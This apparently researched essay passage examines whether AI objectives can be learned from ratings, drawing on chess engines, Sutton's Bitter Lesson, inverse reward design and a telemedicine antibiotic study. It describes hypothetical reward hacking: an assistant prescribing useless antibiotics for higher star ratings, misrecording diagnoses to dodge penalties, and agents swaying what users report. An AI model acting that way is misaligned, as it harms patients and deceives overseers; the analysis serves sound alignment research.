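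The best language model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and most of the others scored close to chance. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, an inconsistency like those found in the checks on Leela.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 matched only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those pairs, so part of the gap to human experts may be easy to close.

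A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort helped Fable 5, which matched only 48% of labels at its lowest effort setting. But even the 77% figure measures agreement between experts, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which experts were right.

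Models have done much better where they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports on eight AI research tasks in which a model designs experiments, a separate program runs them, and the final result gets a score. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, though the margin is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The two tests used different models and measure different skills, so they don't isolate the effect of having a score. In TasteVal, though, a bad idea produces a bad result that the model can learn from before choosing its next experiment.

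## Does the chess record support learning an AI system's objective?

Neural networks did so well at evaluating chess positions that developers might want to stop writing objectives for AI systems and learn those from data too. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Learned evaluations beat handcrafted ones.
2. They won because people couldn't write down everything that matters in a chess position.
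3. An AI system's objective resembles a chess evaluation, because people can't write down everything that matters there either.
4. Developers would find and correct the errors in a learned objective, as they did in chess with match games.

The first premise is true, since Stockfish's networks beat its handcrafted formula with the rest of the program unchanged. But people still write the search algorithm, and the rules of chess still determine who has won.

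### Why the learned evaluations won

Better hardware, more data and training labels taken from existing engines could also explain the networks' success. AlphaZero needed specialised chips, but Stockfish's network beat the engine's hand-written formula on ordinary processors. The formula had also benefited from a lot of computing, since volunteers' machines had spent seven years testing changes to it.

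The networks needed far more data than the handcrafted programs, but a handcrafted formula can only use data to adjust the terms it already has. Even with the best possible weights, Stockfish's old terms couldn't fully reproduce the network's scores. Some of the difference in scores may not affect play, so this result supports the second premise but doesn't prove it.

Stockfish's first networks learned from labels produced by searches that used the handcrafted formula, so their success was partly due to knowledge that people had written down. But AlphaZero shows that a network can learn without such labels.

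The second premise is also too broad. Chess programmers had listed most of the right features, and their main failure was in specifying how much each is worth in a given position. If the same holds for AI systems, people can name honesty, safety and helpfulness as aims but can't write a formula that resolves every conflict between them.

### *The Bitter Lesson*

The best-known general argument for learning over built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton writes that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge. Researchers find it satisfying to build in what they know, and this helps at first, but later it stops helping and even hinders progress, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale. He recommends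 building in only the "meta-methods" by which a system can make its own discoveries.

Chess is the first example in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which attributes Kasparov's 1997 defeat to massive, deep search and notes that learning played little part. AlphaZero is a better example of the lesson than Deep Blue, which doesn't fit neatly because its team prepared for that match mainly by improving the handcrafted evaluation.

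The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that learning only moves the human work somewhere else. The designers of image-recognition networks build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Other people assemble the training data and label it with what they want the system to learn. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge.

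Stockfish partly supports his view. Its developers chose to describe each piece in relation to a king, picked Leela as the teacher and added inputs for threats. But the work left to developers is easier to do well, because training determines how much each input counts.

Sutton's recent statements are milder than the essay's reputation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that researchers fond of prior knowledge have tended to dismiss learning. He considers large language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made good use of enormous computing power but depend on a finite supply of human text. A year earlier, he called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next.

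The essay is about methods and knowledge and has no advice on choosing goals. In chess, the researchers who relied on human knowledge and those who relied on search all wanted their programs to win. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked in 2025 what the reward of a general learning agent would be, and Sutton answered that the reward function "is arbitrary". He said that in chess it is to win, and for a squirrel it might have to do with getting nuts. The agent learns a value function, which predicts the outcome.

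Sutton separates the objective from the estimate, as chess programs do, and his lesson applies to the estimate. Extending it to objectives requires a further argument and an answer to Brooks. Developers who learn an objective from ratings still choose the raters and the question they answer, and those choices determine much of what a written objective would specify.

### An evaluation has a result to match

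The third premise is the weakest. Two programmers who disagree about whether a bishop is worth more than a knight can play thousands of games and count the wins, because the rules of chess define a win. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether an assistant should give a grieving user an honest answer or a comforting one.

A learned reward inherits any bias its judges share, just as a chess network inherits its teacher's biases. If the reward for an answer settles at 4, the answer may be worth 4 and the judges unbiased, or it may be worth 3 and the judges too generous by 1. More ratings from the same judges wouldn't help tell these cases apart, whereas chess programmers can compare a teacher's scores with the results of games.

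Someone defending the comparison with chess could reply that much of what people put into an objective is an estimate. Doctors lower blood pressure to prevent strokes, so researchers can estimate the value of a lower reading from how many patients later have strokes, much as programmers estimate the value of a knight from game results. This is a good reply for the parts of an objective that serve some further end, but it doesn't help people weigh the ends themselves, for example in deciding how much pain a patient should accept for a longer life.

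People can also correct their own judgements. A rating given in ten seconds can differ from one given after an hour's thought or a year's experience, and the difference is evidence of bias. In *TASTE*, safety researchers agreed more after discussing their scores. But somebody has to decide which judgement counts, and people may still disagree after thinking it over. When Patel suggested giving AI systems prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on.

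Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that outside the laboratory and artificial environments such as a simulated Go board, people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly. If he is right, the third premise is partly true. Objectives are hard to write, as evaluations are, but they differ in what a learner can check itself against. The best evidence that objectives can be learned at all comes from outside chess, such as the simulated robot that learned to do backflips.

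### What could replace the match games

Match games are an unusually good test of an evaluation function. The rules of chess determine who won, independently of the evaluation being tested. A developer can run thousands of games, and a lost game harms nobody. But match games can miss a mistake that both versions of the engine share.

Some AI tasks have a test similar to the result of a chess game. DeepSeek ran its model's programs and could tell from the results that its helpfulness reward had gone wrong. For open-ended answers, developers can use a stronger judge, but it costs more and may share the weaker judge's errors.

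The nearest equivalent in medicine is a randomised trial. Suppose 2.0% of patients die within two years under ordinary care, and a new assistant would reduce this to 1.8%. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 73,000 patients in each group, and the result is known only two years later. If the assistant is worse than ordinary care, the trial harms patients who are given it.

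*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes basing more of an AI system's reward on the consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. A health assistant could instead be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A network would choose and combine such signals to suit the user's goal, and would be adjusted over time based on the user's reported satisfaction.

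They expect this to correct many mistakes by trial and error. For example, if a system were maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern could prompt a change to its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

Consequences are a better check than predictions, and the proposal would catch errors that users notice and dislike, but it would do much less about errors they like. User satisfaction is the top-level goal, so the design has no higher goal against which to check whether satisfaction was the right thing to pursue. An agent could also raise its reward by influencing what users report, whereas Stockfish can influence the score of a match only by playing. The fourth premise therefore holds only where developers have a test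 that doesn't depend on the same judgements as the reward and can tolerate the failures needed to find the errors.

### Three ways to set an objective

Given the problems with the third and fourth premises, the chess record is a poor argument for learning the objective. It is a much better argument for writing the objective by hand and learning how to achieve it, as AlphaZero's developers did. That approach worked because the rules of chess state the objective correctly. If a written objective is wrong, learning better ways to achieve it only makes the system more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

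A third option is to write an objective but have the system treat it as evidence of what its author meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't account for it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

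Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights she wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The vector $\tilde\phi$ gives the average amount of each feature the robot would meet in $\tilde M$ if it followed her written reward, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$.

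Since Alice's environment has no lava, the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is 0. Two candidates for $w^*$ that differ only in the weight on lava fit her choice equally well, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her reward. It then plans for the worst of the plausible candidates. Suppose each step costs 1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight (all the values are made up):

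| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −4 | −14 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The robot goes around the lava. In grid simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target and could mistake lava for the target.

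Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. It can't recover what Alice wants unless one of its candidates is close to that. The method also assumes that her mistakes are unsystematic. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gets richer evidence by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining the rewards. This reduced the designers' work and gave better results.

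Russell recommends uncertainty about the objective more generally, because it gives a machine a reason to defer to people. Suppose an assistant thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of costing 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the user knows which case it is and can stop the action, asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the user is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case, asking is worth

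$$8(1-\varepsilon) - 4\varepsilon = 8 - 12\varepsilon$$

so the advantage disappears once the user is wrong a third of the time.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that ordinary training on human ratings discourages a model from asking clarifying questions because it rewards single, highly rated replies. The paper shows that a program can learn to help with fairly complex tasks while uncertain about the user's goal. But the approach needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, and the models in earlier work could differ significantly from real people.

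### A medical assistant scored on patient satisfaction

Suppose an online clinic trains an AI assistant to treat patients with colds and bronchitis, and the reward is the patient's star rating. Antibiotics don't help against the viruses that cause almost all of these illnesses, and they promote resistant bacteria. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, examined 47,695 rated video visits with human clinicians for these conditions, leaving out patients who had another diagnosis that might justify the drugs. The last two columns are calculated from their counts:

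| Patient received | Visits | Five stars | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 4.97 | 0.25 |
| Only other prescriptions | 29,654 | 95.6% | 4.93 | 0.37 |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 4.83 | 0.69 |

After adjustment for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and other factors, the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high when patients got an antibiotic as when they got no prescription. Kambam and colleagues doubt that the difference is meaningful, because clinicians got excellent ratings either way. That is reasonable for human clinicians, who have other reasons not to prescribe useless drugs. But if an assistant is trained only on the ratings, nothing else in its training discourages useless prescriptions, so even a small advantage could teach it to prescribe antibiotics to everyone.

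The antibiotics may not have caused all of the difference. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of patients with coughs in several countries, found that going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them. The problem remains, because an assistant could learn to recognise those patients and prescribe them antibiotics.

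Evidence on whether satisfaction tracks health more broadly is mixed. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed respondents to a national survey of 51,946 American adults. The most satisfied patients had fewer emergency visits but more hospital admissions, higher spending and higher mortality (26% higher, according to Advisory Board, 2012). But Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a Harvard study in which hospitals with higher satisfaction scores had lower mortality and fewer readmissions. Both findings can be right, because one compares patients and the other compares hospitals, and seriously ill people may have more contact with their doctors. Neither finding predicts what would happen if a system were trained to raise satisfaction scores.

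Learning the objective from these ratings would build the preference for antibiotics into the reward. More ratings wouldn't help, and neither would some proposed safeguards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward where models disagree or human ratings vary a lot. Here the ratings vary least for antibiotics, so a discount based on their spread would increase the antibiotics' lead. Doctors' judgements would be a better source than patients' ratings, but only because doctors already know the drugs don't work for these illnesses.

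Writing the objective by hand works well for the part that medicine has settled. A large penalty for antibiotics in these two conditions removes the incentive to prescribe them, as long as the assistant reports the condition honestly. Kambam and colleagues note that efforts to reduce prescribing have led human clinicians to shift diagnoses, for example to sinusitis, which sometimes calls for antibiotics. An assistant that records its own diagnoses could do the same. The clinic also can't ignore satisfaction, because patients' comfort and understanding matter in themselves. It could add satisfaction as a potential, but by the shaping theorem, satisfaction would then have no effect on which policy is best.

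The third option is to start with why the clinic chose star ratings. It used them for trained clinicians, whom it had also taught to avoid unnecessary antibiotics, so the managers probably meant something like "satisfy patients within good medical practice". One candidate objective is the percentage of five-star ratings, and another subtracts 10 points from that percentage for an unnecessary antibiotic (a made-up penalty). If we treat the percentages in the table as the effects of each choice, an antibiotic scores 97.7 under the first objective and 87.7 under the second, while another prescription for the symptoms scores 95.6 under both. An assistant that plans for the worst case chooses the other prescription, which scores at most 2.1 points less than the antibiotic.

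This is the right choice, but the method could easily have missed it. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 14.8% of the rated visits. If the method assumes that the managers knew this and were content with the results, it will treat their choice of score as evidence that they didn't mind the prescribing. Someone also has to include the penalty among the candidates, which requires much of the medical knowledge needed to write it into the reward.

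Alice's robot can usually stop safely when it is unsure, but withholding an antibiotic from a patient who turns out to have bacterial pneumonia could be fatal. The assistant should take unclear cases to a clinician instead of asking the patient, because a patient hoping for antibiotics may well be wrong more than a third of the time. For this assistant, the clinic would do best to write down the settled rules, learn to predict which patients will get worse, and treat the star rating as partial evidence of good care. The clinic should also check the diagnoses and later health of a random sample of patients, including those who gave five stars.
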